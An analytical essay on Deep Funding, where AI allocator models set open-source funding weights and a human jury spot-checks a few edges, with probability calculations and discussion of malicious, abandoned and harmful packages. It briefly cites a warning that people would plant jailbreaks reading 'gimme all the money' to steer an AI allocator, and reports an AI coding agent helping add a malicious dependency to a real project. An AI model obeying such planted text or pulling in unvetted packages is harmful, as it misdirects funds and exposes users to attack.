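# Spot-Checks and Exclusion Lists as Safeguards in AI-Allocated Open-Source Funding

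## How Deep Funding turns a few human judgments into payments

Deep Funding divides money among open-source software projects and the packages they rely on. It grew out of Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs on open-source code. AI models, or people trading with their help, propose a share of the money for every package. A human jury then judges a small number of those shares, and its answers determine which proposals did well. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, provided $200,000 for the first experiment in the winter of 2024–25, according to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), a study of the jury's early votes. A later round, run with the grants organisation Gitcoin, has $350,000 to give out.

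An allocation can be about right overall and still pay someone it should not. Suppose a round has a rule that certain "barred" packages must receive nothing, such as those that carry malicious code or that their maintainers abandoned years ago. The models propose shares for thousands of packages, and the jury looks at a few hundred shares at most. A small sample is often enough to find out which of two models comes closer to human opinion in general. It may not be enough to enforce a rule against paying barred packages, because one payment through an unexamined link between projects would break the rule.

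### From a graph to a payment

Deep Funding passes money down a dependency graph, a map of which software projects rely on which others. Each link from a project to a package it uses is called an edge. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes the market-based version of the system, which has two layers of edges. The first layer runs from the target, in this case Ethereum as a whole, to the seed repositories, the projects that the round funds directly. These include go-ethereum, a program for running an Ethereum node, and Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum applications. The second layer runs from each seed repository to its own dependencies.

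Every edge has a weight between 0 and 1, which is the share of credit, and so of money, that flows along it. The weights on the edges from a project to its dependencies must sum to 1, so whatever a barred package collects comes out of the shares of the project's other dependencies.

A seed repository's originality score is the share of funding it keeps for its own work, and the rest goes to its dependencies. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the Brave browser might score 0.2, because it is a fork (a modified copy) of Chromium, while Solidity might score 0.8, because its developers try to minimize dependencies.

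To find what a package receives, multiply along each path from the target down to the package, then add up the paths:

payment to C = M × Σ [ W(T→S) × (1 − OS(S)) × W(S→C) ]

M is the pool of money, T is the target, C is the package, W is the weight of an edge, and OS(S) is the originality score of seed S. The sum runs over every seed that uses C.

The organisers' status update on the Gitcoin round, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, gives a hypothetical example in which go-ethereum has a weight of 0.1 and so receives $35,000 from a pool of $350,000. With an originality score of 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. If we extend the example to include a small library with a weight of 0.05 among those dependencies, the library gets $350. It gets another $350 if it also has a weight of 0.1 among the dependencies of a second seed, which has a weight of 0.02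 and an originality score of 50%. The library's total is then $700, or 0.2% of the pool.

A juror's verdict applies to a single edge, so it is not enough to enforce a rule that bars a whole package. If forty seeds use the package, it has forty edges, and the payments through them are added together. Setting the weight of one edge to zero still leaves the package receiving money through the other thirty-nine.

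### Distilled human judgement

Asking a jury to set several thousand weights is impractical, so Buterin proposes having the jury choose among complete sets of weights instead of writing its own. He named this approach "distilled human judgement" in February 2025.

Many entrants submit an allocator model, meaning an AI model (or a person using one) that proposes weights for the whole graph. Jurors judge a few edges, called spot-checks, and the entrants do not know which ones. The organisers then score every model by how well its weights agree with the jurors' answers. The best-fitting model, or a blend of the best few, supplies the weights for the entire graph, including the great majority of edges that no juror saw.

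The contest relies mostly on entrants not knowing which edges the jury will judge, so that they have to try to get all of them right. Yeung and colleagues make the same point about traders, comparing them to a student who must study every topic because any of them may come up in the exam. But a student can pass an exam with one topic badly wrong, and a model can win a contest in the same way. The jury's answers determine the winner but don't correct its errors on edges that nobody judged. On those edges, a winning model may allocate money to any number of barred packages, so long as its rivals fit the judged edges worse.

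Buterin would not let a single AI model decide alone because he expects people to respond by putting a jailbreak plus "gimme all the money" in as many places as they can, according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025). He prefers what he calls info finance, which uses markets to draw out information.

In the first experiment, the jury's input was small relative to the size of the graph. Jurors compared two projects at a time, saying which mattered more and by how many times. *deepfunding jury analysis* records that 51 jurors gave 611 such answers between 24 December 2024 and 31 March 2025. Of these, 402 covered 35 of Ethereum's direct dependencies, and 209 covered 144 of the about 5,000 packages in the layer below, or roughly 3%. A barred package is most likely to be in that lower layer, because people pick the seed repositories more or less by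 name, while the packages those repositories depend on are included automatically.

Model builders had until 30 June 2025 to enter the contest that went with this graph. According to the organisers' post *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the prize pool was $30,000, and entrants had to publish a detailed account of their methods to qualify.

### The trial, and the move to a market

Late in 2025 the organisers ran a trial on 45 repositories belonging to three groups of Ethereum developers. Jurors compared these repositories with one another, and the public file of answers used in the trial contains 628 comparisons. Other accounts give about 650 or 700, and the organisers have said that they hold more answers in reserve. Of the public comparisons, 407 were for training the models and validating them publicly during the contest, and the organisers used the rest to determine the final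 ranking. The trial did not test the dependency layer.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes two ways the organisers used the jurors' answers. The first was a contest in the style of Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It drew 30 entries, and the winning model's weights determined how funds were divided among the repositories through a payment service called Drips. The second was a prediction market on the same question, in which traders and model builders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions.

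In such a market, each repository has a token that pays out, in dollars, the weight the jury gives that repository. A full set of tokens, one for each repository, costs a dollar and pays back a dollar, because the weights sum to 1. If the jurors' answers imply a weight of 0.03 for a repository, its token pays three cents. A trader who expects that weight and sees the token priced at two cents buys it, which pushes the price up. The price becomes a running prediction of the jury's weight, so a funding round can distribute money according to prices without waiting for the jury to judge everything.

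Originality scores trade in a similar way. Each seed has an "UP" token that pays its originality score and a "DOWN" token that pays the remainder. Suppose a project buys its own UP token until the price reaches a dollar, hoping to pass none of its money on. If the jury later puts its originality at 80%, the token pays 80 cents, and anyone who bought at a dollar loses 20 cents per token to the people who bet against the project.

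Yeung and colleagues preferred a market to a contest for several reasons. In a contest with prizes, builders gain by submitting many models in the hope that one happens to fit, but in a market they lose money on every bad guess. Traders can also stick to the repositories they know, while contestants have to fill in every weight in the graph. And a market can run repeatedly with less manual work.

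In their design, tokens for a seed's dependencies have an extra condition and pay out only if the jury evaluates that seed's list. If it doesn't, a trader who mispriced a package on the list neither gains nor loses from the mistake. As in the exam argument, traders are supposed to price every list carefully because they don't know in advance which ones the jury will choose.

The organisers gave ten model builders a subsidy to trade in the trial. Five made a profit and three took a minor loss, which the organisers counted as good news. I think this is weak evidence about barred packages.

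 Ten traders and 45 well-known repositories make a poor test for a market in thousands of obscure ones.

The trial also exposed a problem with liquidity, the money that the organisers put into a market so that traders have someone to trade with. They put in about $44,000 and got back about $38,000, and they regard the $6,000 loss as the price of the information. Prices hardly move from where they started if there is too much liquidity, and they swing wildly if there is too little. The starting price probably decides the outcome for a dependency worth a few dollars, since few traders will study a package for so little.

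### The GG24 round

GG24 is the 24th round of Gitcoin's grants programme. Gitcoin says the $350,000 comes from itself and the Ethereum Foundation. Of the round's 98 seed repositories, 44 carried over from the trial and one is Deep Funding's own. The other 53 came from a list of 201 candidates, which the trial's winning model ranked and the operators then trimmed by hand.

Market prices set all three kinds of number in the payment formula: the weights of the seeds, their originality scores and the weights of their dependencies. Human judgment can override these prices only when they are volatile or someone suspects manipulation. A juror who gives an edge almost no weight does not cancel the payment, because the juror's answer determines which traders profit rather than which packages get money.

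When the organisers posted their update, they had collected 50 judgments on originality, 200 on seeds and 240 on dependencies. A committee of three accepts only judgments with strong written reasons, so fewer may count in the end. The organisers planned to end the round when Gitcoin's following round, GG25, concludes, then publish the evaluations, settle with the traders and fix the allocations. Gitcoin's overview of GG24 lists results for other parts of the programme but no Deep Funding payouts. Web searches in October 2026 found no settlement or payout notice, though one may exist.

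Allan Niemerg, one of the operators, built Verdict, the jury's voting app, and describes the work in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. For the dependency layer, he began with 13,099 pairs of a seed and a package. Many of the packages were there only because another package depended on them, so he had an AI agent search each seed's code and discard whatever the project did not use directly. He reports that the agent classed roughly 79% of the pairs as unused or indirect, and that 5,314 remained. These figures are inconsistent, since a 79% cut would leave about 2,750 pairs, and 5,314 is 41% of the original list. The exact count seems safer to use than the rounded percentage.

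An AI model then compared the surviving packages two at a time, and Niemerg turned its answers into weights. The weights set the starting prices in the dependency market. They also appeared in Verdict as a pre-filled table for a seed's maintainers to correct, and a maintainer might change four to seven of 70 entries. Maintainers rarely did this unprompted, and almost all the dependency judgments came from sessions in which Devansh Mehta, another operator, sat with them in person or on a call.

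In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reasoned that most jurors would edit only a few of the numbers, and so built an entry mainly on the AI's draft. Adding other public signals and tuning the mix to the jury's 162 released dependency weights cut the error by only about 12%. This was one contestant's result on data already seen, but it suggests that the jury's weights still contain much of the AI's draft. If the draft gives money to a barred package, the maintainer has to notice it in the table and change it.

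### An example with five barred packages

The example below follows a barred package through the whole system, using one set of numbers that is close to GG24's but somewhat simplified.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Pool | $350,000 |
| Seed repositories | 98 |
| Originality score of every seed | 80% |
| Money for dependencies | $70,000 |
| Edges from seeds to dependencies | 5,314 |
| Average payment per edge | about $13 |
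| Edges that the jury checks, at random | 240 |
| Sampling fraction | about 4.5% |
| Barred packages | 5, with one edge each |

The sampling fraction is the number of edges checked divided by the total number of edges. At the average payment, the five barred packages would together collect about $66. That is trivial compared with $350,000, but it would still break the rule that these packages must receive nothing.

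Real payments would be far more uneven than a flat $13 per edge. Ash, another contestant, gives some of the jury's final weights for Prysm, a program that helps run the Ethereum network. The cryptography library gnark-crypto has a weight of 0.20, while go-bip39, which Prysm uses once when setting up keys, has 0.0002. Suppose Prysm receives 1% of the pool and keeps 80% of that share, leaving $700 for its dependencies. Then gnark-crypto gets $140 and go-bip39 gets 14 cents. A barred package could fall at either end of that range.

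The random draw is the largest departure from what happened. Most of GG24's roughly 240 dependency judgments came from sessions with maintainers, and a session covers one project's list at a time. The 162 weights the organisers released all belong to three seeds (Prysm, Hardhat and Checkpointz). If the other judgments cluster in the same way, the 240 would cover the lists of four or five seeds and leave more than ninety seeds with no human check. A random draw would spread the same number of judgments thinly over the whole graph. A barred package that lands under a seed by chance has about the same odds of being checked either way. But when judgments are clustered, someone who knows which maintainers met with Mehta can make a check less likely by placing a package under a different seed.

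The number of edges is also uncertain. The 2026 contest for dependency weights covered only 3,677 edges under 83 seeds, according to entries in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. On that smaller graph, the same $70,000 would be about $19 per edge, and 240 checks would cover 6.5% of the edges.

Assuming that each barred package has a single edge is also a simplification. The organisers expect to pay about 3,000 repositories, including seeds. If that figure and the 5,314 edges describe the same graph, the average dependency has nearly two edges, and popular packages have many more. A random check is more likely to find a package with several edges, and that package can also be paid through more paths.

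## Three kinds of package that funders want to exclude

Funders want to exclude three kinds of package: malicious packages, which attack the people who install them; abandoned packages, which nobody maintains; and harmful packages, which work as intended but serve a purpose the funder objects to. These groups differ in how common they are and in who would receive the money, and a flat ban suits some of them much better than others.

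GG24 has no such ban. Its entry rules applied only to new seed repositories, which needed a commit (a recorded change to the code) in the last three months and could not be self-described apps. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, repositories carried over from the trial were exempt from these rules, and the operators describe no equivalent test for dependencies. The operators can override market prices, but this power does not replace a ban because it covers only problems in the market itself. Gitcoin's *About This Round* gives the example of models that assign zero to every repository except one.

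### Constraints and weights

A weight trades a package's faults against its usefulness. Under a weight, a badly run library that half of Ethereum relies on can still earn more than a well-run library with few users. A constraint rules out payment at any level of usefulness. Suppose u is the share a package would earn for its usefulness alone, and c is the cost that the funder assigns to its fault. Then:

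with a weight: share = max(0, u − c)

with a constraint: share = 0 if the package is barred, and u otherwise

In both cases the funder then scales up the other shares so that they sum to 1. For example, gnark-crypto has a weight of 0.20 among Prysm's dependencies. If it had a fault with a penalty of 0.05, it would keep a share of 0.15 if the funder treated the fault as a weight, and nothing if the funder treated it as a constraint. With the same fault, go-bip39, which has a weight of 0.0002, would get nothing either way.

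The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimizing rights violations. If respecting rights only meant minimizing the total number of violations, it would be right to violate one person's rights whenever this prevented two similar violations.

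A funder can treat avoiding payments to malicious packages as a goal or as a constraint. If the goal is to minimize such payments, a reviewer who knows about one of $13 might leave it in place, because the hour it takes to remove it would be enough to find two others. Under a constraint, the reviewer has to remove it. Nozick based side constraints on the idea that people are ends in themselves, but that reason does not carry over so easily, because a $13 payment to a malicious package does not obviously use anyone as a means. The funder needs some other reason for a constraint, such as the law or not wanting to support an attacker at all.

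There is also a practical reason to exclude malicious packages, because Deep Funding's markets price usefulness and attackers want useful packages. Saša Zdjelar of the security company ReversingLabs argues that criminals have moved from obscure projects to widely used ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025*. A malicious package may well have a high u, so it would still receive a large payment after a moderate cost was subtracted.

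The case for weighing harm heavily against benefits, rather than treating it as a constraint, rests mostly on uncertainty. Every package carries some risk of being malicious, so a funder that may never take that risk can't pay anyone. The funder could instead forbid a payment only when the risk passes a threshold. But Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that several acts can each fall below such a threshold while their combined risk is well above it.

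A funding round is a good example of this. Suppose each of the 5,314 edges independently has a 0.1% chance of leading to a malicious package. Few people would refuse a payment over a risk of one in a thousand. The chance that at least one payment goes wrong is

1 − 0.999^5314 ≈ 99.5%

and the expected number of bad payments is about five. The funder would be allowed to make every payment separately, and would almost certainly break its own rule by making all of them.

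A large cost avoids this contradiction because the funder can multiply it by the probability of harm, but it penalizes small packages disproportionately. Weights never exceed 1, so a cost of 1 is enough to cancel payment to any package that is certainly malicious, just as a constraint would. The same cost takes 0.02 from the share of a package with a 2% chance of being malicious. A package with a weight of 0.20 loses only a tenth of its share, but the average weight in a list of 70 packages is about 0.014, so a typical package would lose everything.

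A constraint also doesn't let funders weigh the harm of mistakes. Wrongly barring a good library takes money from someone who earned it, and a funder who thinks only about avoiding payments to bad packages will do this too often. Nozick left open whether side constraints should be set aside to prevent a catastrophe.

The most workable arrangement is probably to exclude any package that someone has shown to be malicious, however useful it is, and to weigh the costs when deciding how hard to look for others. The round could still fund malicious packages that no one has identified.

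### Malicious packages

Some packages are malicious from the start. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* attributes more than 800 of the malicious packages it identified in 2025 to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation. Nearly 43% of these had names that referred to common developer tools, so that a hurried programmer would mistake them for routine add-ons. The attacker is both the author and the payee of such a package, so any funding it receives goes to the attacker.

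Such a package can receive money from a round like GG24 only if a real project uses it. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a report from Google's security researchers, describes such a case. North Korean attackers reportedly uploaded malicious packages with cryptocurrency themes, and an AI coding agent then helped write a commit that added one of them to a legitimate trading project. If that project had been a seed, the edge would have been genuine. Niemerg's AI agent, which discarded packages that a seed's code did not use directly, would have had no reason to discard this one.

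In other cases, attackers hijack a good package for a few hours. In September 2025 an attacker used a fake support email to get into the account of a developer who published chalk and debug on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Chalk colours text in a terminal and debug prints diagnostic messages, and a great many programs use them. The attacker published new versions of these and other packages that redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attacker's wallets. The bad versions stayed up for about two hours.

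In March 2026, something similar happened to axios, a web-request package with more than 100 million downloads a week. Vanderlee and Carrera report that North Korean attackers tricked its maintainer into giving up control of an account and that npm removed the malicious versions within three hours. Google still had to help affected customers in at least 13 countries.

The money in these cases would probably go to the honest maintainer. Drips, the payment service that the trial used, pays whoever can add a wallet address to a file in a project's repository. The chalk and debug attacker controlled an account on npm, which distributes finished packages, but not the repositories where the developers write the code. If GG24 pays in the same way, the attacker could not have redirected the payment without also breaking into a repository.

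A permanent ban on every package that has ever carried malicious code would punish maintainers whose packages were hijacked, possibly many at once. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that appeared on npm in September 2025, stole maintainers' credentials and used them to publish infected updates. Sonatype estimates that it compromised more than 500 packages within days. A sensible rule would bar a hijacked package only until its owner regains control, or bar the attacker instead of the package.

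The hardest cases are trusted maintainers who turn out to be hostile. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz-utils, a set of compression tools found in most Linux systems. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed its maintainer, an unpaid volunteer named Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden back door into servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later while investigating why logins had become slow.

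A funding round in January 2024 would have had good reason to fund xz-utils, because it was important, it had little money, and a competent developer was improving it. The attacker was one of two maintainers, either of whom could have put a wallet address in the repository, so the attacker might have collected the whole payment. Xz-utils was not yet on any public list of malicious packages, and a juror looking at the repository would have had little reason to be suspicious. Collin, the other maintainer, has since removed the back door and continued the project, so a ban today would penalize him.

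### Abandoned packages

"Abandoned" covers at least three situations. A package may be unmaintained, with nobody fixing its bugs or security holes. It may be finished and need no more work. Or its maintainer may want to continue but lack the money. An idle repository looks much the same in all three cases, but a funder would want to treat them very differently.

Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, carefully separated unmaintained packages from finished ones. They started with the 1,063,835 packages on npm in 2020 and kept the 36,164 that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They then dropped 940 that shared a repository with other packages and 7,124 that had never been active enough to tell whether activity had stopped, which left 28,100.

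The researchers counted a package as abandoned if it carried an explicit notice, such as a line in its documentation saying that maintenance had ended, or if its activity stopped abruptly. The activity test required at least two years with ten or more recorded events a year, followed by two years with none. They found that allowing even three commits a year, or shortening the period of inactivity, brought in too many finished packages.

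By this strict definition, 4,108 of the 28,100 packages, or 15%, became abandoned during the six years. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers left out doubtful cases. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) as the others, so an allocator model that relies on popularity measures would have little basis for giving them lower weights.

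Abandoned packages also tend to stay in dependency graphs. Miller and colleagues followed 2,288 projects that were still active after one of their dependencies was abandoned. By September 2023, 419 of them (18%) had removed the dependency, taking 13.5 months on average. An explicit notice of abandonment made removal 1.58 times as likely at any given time.

If GG24's graph has the same 15% rate, about 800 of its 5,314 edges lead to abandoned packages, and those packages would receive about $10,500 of the $70,000 for dependencies. This is a rough guess, because the graph includes software from other registries and the seeds are mostly well-kept projects, but it is still far more than the five barred packages in the example. Abandoned packages are a common problem for a funder who bars them, whereas malicious packages are probably rare in a graph like this.

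Much looser tests give much larger numbers. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) counted any package without a release in the last 12 months as abandoned, which included about 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages, or 62%. The researchers warned that this was likely an overestimate, since many npm packages are a few lines long and may need no more work. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) found that about one in four libraries on Maven, the main registry for Java, does not survive beyond the year of its creation.

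GG24's rule, which requires a commit in the last three months, is stricter still. The table compares xz-utils in February 2024, when Jia Tan was about to release the back door, with a hypothetical small library that correctly checks whether a value is a list. The library had a few commits a year while its author was still improving it, and its last commit and release were 18 months ago.

| Test for abandonment | Finished library | xz-utils, February 2024 |
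|---|---|---|
| No commit for 3 months (GG24) | Abandoned | Active |
| No release for 12 months | Abandoned | Active |
| 2 years of silence after 2 years of regular activity | Not abandoned | Active |

The finished library fails GG24's test of recent activity, while the project with a hostile maintainer passes. The test doesn't protect against this kind of attack because an attacker has to commit often to win trust. It is also easy to pass on purpose, since correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation counts as a commit.

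Funders could instead check whether maintainers answer bug reports. *What About Our Bug?* examined 30,340 reports across 500 of the npm packages that other packages rely on most, and found a median responsiveness of 70%. The maintainer of a finished library can still reply when something breaks, even after years without a commit. But this test needs enough bug reports, and a tiny library may have none.

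Developers disagree about how much abandonment matters. Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers who had relied on an abandoned package. Some described problems, such as being unable to move to a new version of a programming language. Others reported no meaningful effect, and none of them had experienced a security hole caused by an abandoned dependency, though several worried about one. One interviewee argued that abandonment forces users to prepare for trouble even if the software still works.

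*Designing Abandabot*, by Miller, He and colleagues, reports interviews with another 22 maintainers, whose concern about abandonment depended on how they used the package. They were more concerned if it was deeply integrated into their code, did something essential, had no good replacement, or would soon break because of changes elsewhere. A parser for the programming language TypeScript has to be updated as the language changes, while isarray, which does roughly what the imaginary library does, could go unmaintained for a long time without causing trouble. The same abandoned package can therefore be a serious problem for one seed and no problem for another, and a ban on the whole package can't easily account for that difference.

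The money may sit unclaimed because nobody is watching the repository. This wastes money that active projects could have used but does little other harm. GG24's organisers already plan to track how many of the roughly 3,000 repositories ever claim their funds.

The money may also reach someone who has taken over the project. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, handed it to a developer who seemed willing to look after it. The new maintainer added code to steal cryptocurrency, as *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recounts. A takeover can also happen without the maintainer's consent. Vanderlee and Carrera warn that an attacker can buy the expired domain behind a maintainer's email address, receive the password-reset messages and take control of the registry account.

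Or the payment may revive the project. Most open-source maintainers are unpaid, and lack of time is a common reason for leaving. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study of popular GitHub projects in which maintainers had abandoned 16%, and someone took over 41% of those. A few dollars will not pay for anyone's time, but a larger payment might, and a ban would rule it out for the projects that need it most.

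Abandonment therefore seems a poor reason to ban a package outright. A funder could lower the weight of a package whose maintainers no longer respond, or hold its payment until someone suitable comes forward. A ban makes more sense when a maintainer has announced that the project is over and nobody will use the money.

### Harmful packages

A harmful package is one that funders object to because of what people do with it. It contains no hidden attack, and its maintainers may be excellent. Examples might include a library for identifying faces in surveillance footage, a toolkit for sending spam, or a program that profits by reordering other people's Ethereum transactions. The best-known dispute of this kind in Ethereum is over Tornado Cash, which hides where cryptocurrency came from.

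Scanning the code cannot settle such a case. A scanner can detect that a program reads certain files or contacts a certain server, but the code that matches two faces can be identical in a phone's unlocking feature and in a police database. People who agree about what the software does may still disagree about whether to fund it.

The closest category in the malware statistics is what Sonatype calls potentially unwanted applications. It includes frameworks for running spam bots on messaging apps, which do not necessarily harm the developer who installs them, as well as empty packages and demonstrations with passwords left in the code. A scanner can find more spam bots, but a person has to decide whether they are acceptable.

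An open-source licence cannot rule out uses that a funder finds appalling, because the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition does not allow a licence to forbid use in any particular field, such as business or genetic research. If a developer bans military use, for example, the software is no longer open source under that definition.

Excluding a seed also takes money from its dependencies. Suppose a funder bars a seed that would have received 1% of GG24's pool, with an originality score of 80%. The seed loses $2,800, and its dependencies lose the $700 that would have passed through it, even though most of them are probably ordinary, unobjectionable libraries. The funder could still pay the $700 directly to the dependencies, but then it would be paying them for their usefulness to a project it considers harmful.

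### How common malicious packages are

Published counts of malicious packages differ widely. Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 in the same year. Both companies sell protection against such packages, so they have a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

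Most of the gap seems to come from what each company counts. Sonatype classes 55.9% of its total as repository abuse, which includes packages that exist only to spread spam links or collect tokens from tea.xyz, a scheme that rewards open-source developers. One campaign published 169,538 packages, more than a third of the year's total. Potentially unwanted applications make up another 27.5%. Without these two classes, about 75,000 packages remain, still over seven times ReversingLabs' figure.

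The two companies' totals are much closer outside npm. Sonatype found over 99% of its malware on npm, which leaves fewer than about 4,500 packages on other registries. ReversingLabs found 90% on npm, which leaves about 1,000. The totals for the other registries therefore differ by a factor of less than five, compared with about 45 overall. Mass publication on npm probably accounts for most of the difference, although the companies may also detect malware differently.

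In *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, GitHub, which owns npm, reports 7,197 malware advisories in 2025, up 69% from 4,268 in 2024. That is fairly close to ReversingLabs' total and its reported growth of 73%.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a non-profit industry group, keeps a public database of malicious packages. Vanderlee and Carrera report that its count grew by 1,444% between 2024 and 2025. The gap between this growth and GitHub's 69% suggests that a few mass campaigns were recorded in one database but not the other. The numbers assigned to 2026 records in OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, which publishes these reports, have already passed 18,700, but they are not an official total.

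OpenSSF's database also includes packages that attackers published through stolen accounts and packages that security researchers uploaded as part of their work. A funder who barred every name in the database could therefore exclude developers whose accounts were stolen, along with the people who write malware.

None of these totals gives the rate of malicious packages in a curated graph. If npm holds four million packages and GG24's edges were a random sample of them, Sonatype's count would imply about 600 edges leading to malicious packages, and ReversingLabs' count would imply 13. Both estimates are probably far too high, because attackers publish most of these packages in bulk, hardly any real project uses them, and a package enters GG24's graph only if a seed uses it.

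The registry totals may mislead in the opposite direction for hijackings, because attackers choose popular packages, which seeds are likely to depend on. A graph with no purpose-built malware could easily contain several packages that attackers will hijack in the next year. Comparing GG24's list of packages with the public records would take very little effort and would at least give a count of the known cases.

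### Harm and the size of the payment

The size of a bad payment measures the damage reasonably well when the harm is waste, but not for every kind of harm. If an abandoned library's payment sits unclaimed, the loss is the amount of the payment, so losing $140 is ten times as bad as losing $14.

It works badly for malicious packages. They do most of their damage when people install them, and the axios attack would have been just as serious if axios had received no funding. A small payment can still do harm by making a package look respectable. Sonatype observes that developers under deadline pressure are likely to install a package that looks right, with a plausible description and a reasonable number of downloads. Saying in the description that a well-known Ethereum fund supports the project would add to that impression, whether the fund paid $5 or $5,000.

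A small sum can also pay for an attack. Registering an ordinary domain costs roughly $10 to $15 a year, about as much as the average payment per edge in the example. A maintainer's expired email domain may cost no more, and whoever buys it may be able to take over a package with millions of users.

Funders may object to paying a harmful package any amount. Sanctions law can forbid all payments to a listed person, and a donor who refuses to support surveillance software would probably object even to a payment of 14 cents.

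## How often a random check reaches a barred package

Gitcoin describes Deep Funding's jurors as evaluating "randomly sampled edges". GG24's sessions with maintainers did not follow that description closely, but this section starts with a random draw because a funder can then calculate how often the jury will see a barred package. It also assumes, in the spot-check's favour, that jurors recognise every barred package they see, which real jurors may not, and that their verdict stops the payment instead of only settling traders' bets.

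### The chance of seeing at least one

Suppose a graph has N edges, K of them lead to barred packages, and the jury checks n different edges at random. The jury then has an n/N chance of checking any particular one of those K edges. In the example with five barred packages, that chance is 240/5,314, or 4.5%.

With several barred edges, it is easier to start from the chance that the jury misses all of them. The first barred edge has to fall among the 5,074 edges that the jury doesn't check, out of 5,314. If it does, the second has to fall among the remaining 5,073 unchecked edges, out of 5,313, and so on:

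chance of missing all five = (5074/5314) × (5073/5313) × (5072/5312) × (5071/5311) × (5070/5310) ≈ 79%

So the jury sees at least one of the five in about 21% of draws. The general formula is

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a fixed collection when nothing goes back in. If K is small compared with N, the simpler expression 1 − (1 − n/N)^K gives nearly the same answer.

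A draw that includes any of the five would usually include only one. The chance of including two or more is about 2%, and the chance of including all five is about one in 5.5 million. The odds are a little better in the smaller graph of 3,677 edges, where 240 checks would include at least one of five barred edges in about 29% of draws.

Adding checks improves the odds slowly. On the larger graph, the jury needs about 690 checks for an even chance of seeing at least one of the five, and about 2,400, or 45% of the graph, for a 95% chance. The larger figure is ten times the number of dependency judgments that GG24's organisers had collected. To have a 95% chance of seeing all five, the jury would have to check about 5,260 edges, leaving only 54 unchecked.

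A tenfold increase looks out of reach for a volunteer jury. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation both shared the jury app's announcement, which brought in roughly 20 serious jurors.

### How much of the problem a check removes

The chance of seeing at least one barred edge is useful if a single discovery triggers a larger response, such as pausing the round to review the whole graph. If the jury only corrects the edges it sees, the share of barred edges it stops matters more to the funder. Each barred edge has the same chance of being checked, n/N, however many others there are. On average, the jury therefore stops K × n/N barred edges, and the expected share is n/N, the sampling fraction.

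The table shows this for 240 checks on 5,314 edges.

| Barred edges in the graph | Chance of seeing at least one | Expected number stopped | Expected number still paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.9 | 19 |
| 65 | 95% | 2.9 | 62 |
| 800 | almost 100% | 36 | 764 |

The jury becomes more likely to find something as the problem grows, but the share it removes stays at 4.5%. The last row uses the earlier rough estimate that 15% of the edges lead to abandoned packages. A jury would certainly notice abandonment on that scale, and could estimate the true rate at between about 10% and 20%. The round would still pay those packages about $10,000 of the $10,500 they stood to receive.

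Repeating the round also helps only slowly. If the jury draws a fresh sample each time and the graph doesn't change, a particular barred edge has an even chance of being sampled at least once in about 15 rounds.

Buterin has illustrated distilled human judgement with a jury that answers 100 questions out of a million. If five of the million edges were barred, the jury would see at least one of them in about one draw in 2,000. Five in a million is a much lower rate than five in 5,314, so it may be fairer to keep the rate the same, which gives about 940 barred edges. The jury would then see at least one in about 9% of draws. On average, it would stop about 0.1 barred edges per draw and let the rest through.

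Yet 100 answers may be plenty for choosing between models, which is what Buterin had in mind. Suppose one model is closer to the jury's view than its rival on 60% of all edges. On 100 random edges, the better model comes out ahead about 97% of the time. This figure is practically the same whether the graph has ten thousand edges or a million, because the reliability of the comparison depends on how many edges the jury checks. Graph size does matter for preventing bad payments, since the number prevented depends on the fraction of edges checked.

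### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the jury checks its 240 edges and finds no barred package. If a share p of all edges were barred, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)^240. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest share still reasonably compatible with the result. For n checked edges, this share is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

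With 240 checks, 3/240 is 1.25%, or about 66 of the graph's 5,314 edges. The exact calculation gives about 65. A clean sample could therefore still miss thirteen times as many barred packages as the example contains. At the average payment, 65 barred edges would receive about $860 in total.

The 95% confidence means that if the graph had more than about 65 barred edges, fewer than one draw in 20 would contain none. It doesn't mean that 65 is likely, or that the true number has a 95% chance of being lower. The funder's conclusion should also depend on what it had reason to believe before the draw.

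For example, suppose the funder initially thinks it equally likely that the graph has no barred edges or exactly five. With none, the sample is certain to be clean, and with five, it has a 79% chance of being clean. A clean sample should therefore lower the probability of five barred edges from 50% to about 44%. If the choice were between none and 65 barred edges, the same clean sample would lower the probability of 65 from 50% to about 5%. A clean sample is therefore strong evidence against a widespread problem but very weak evidence against a handful of bad packages.

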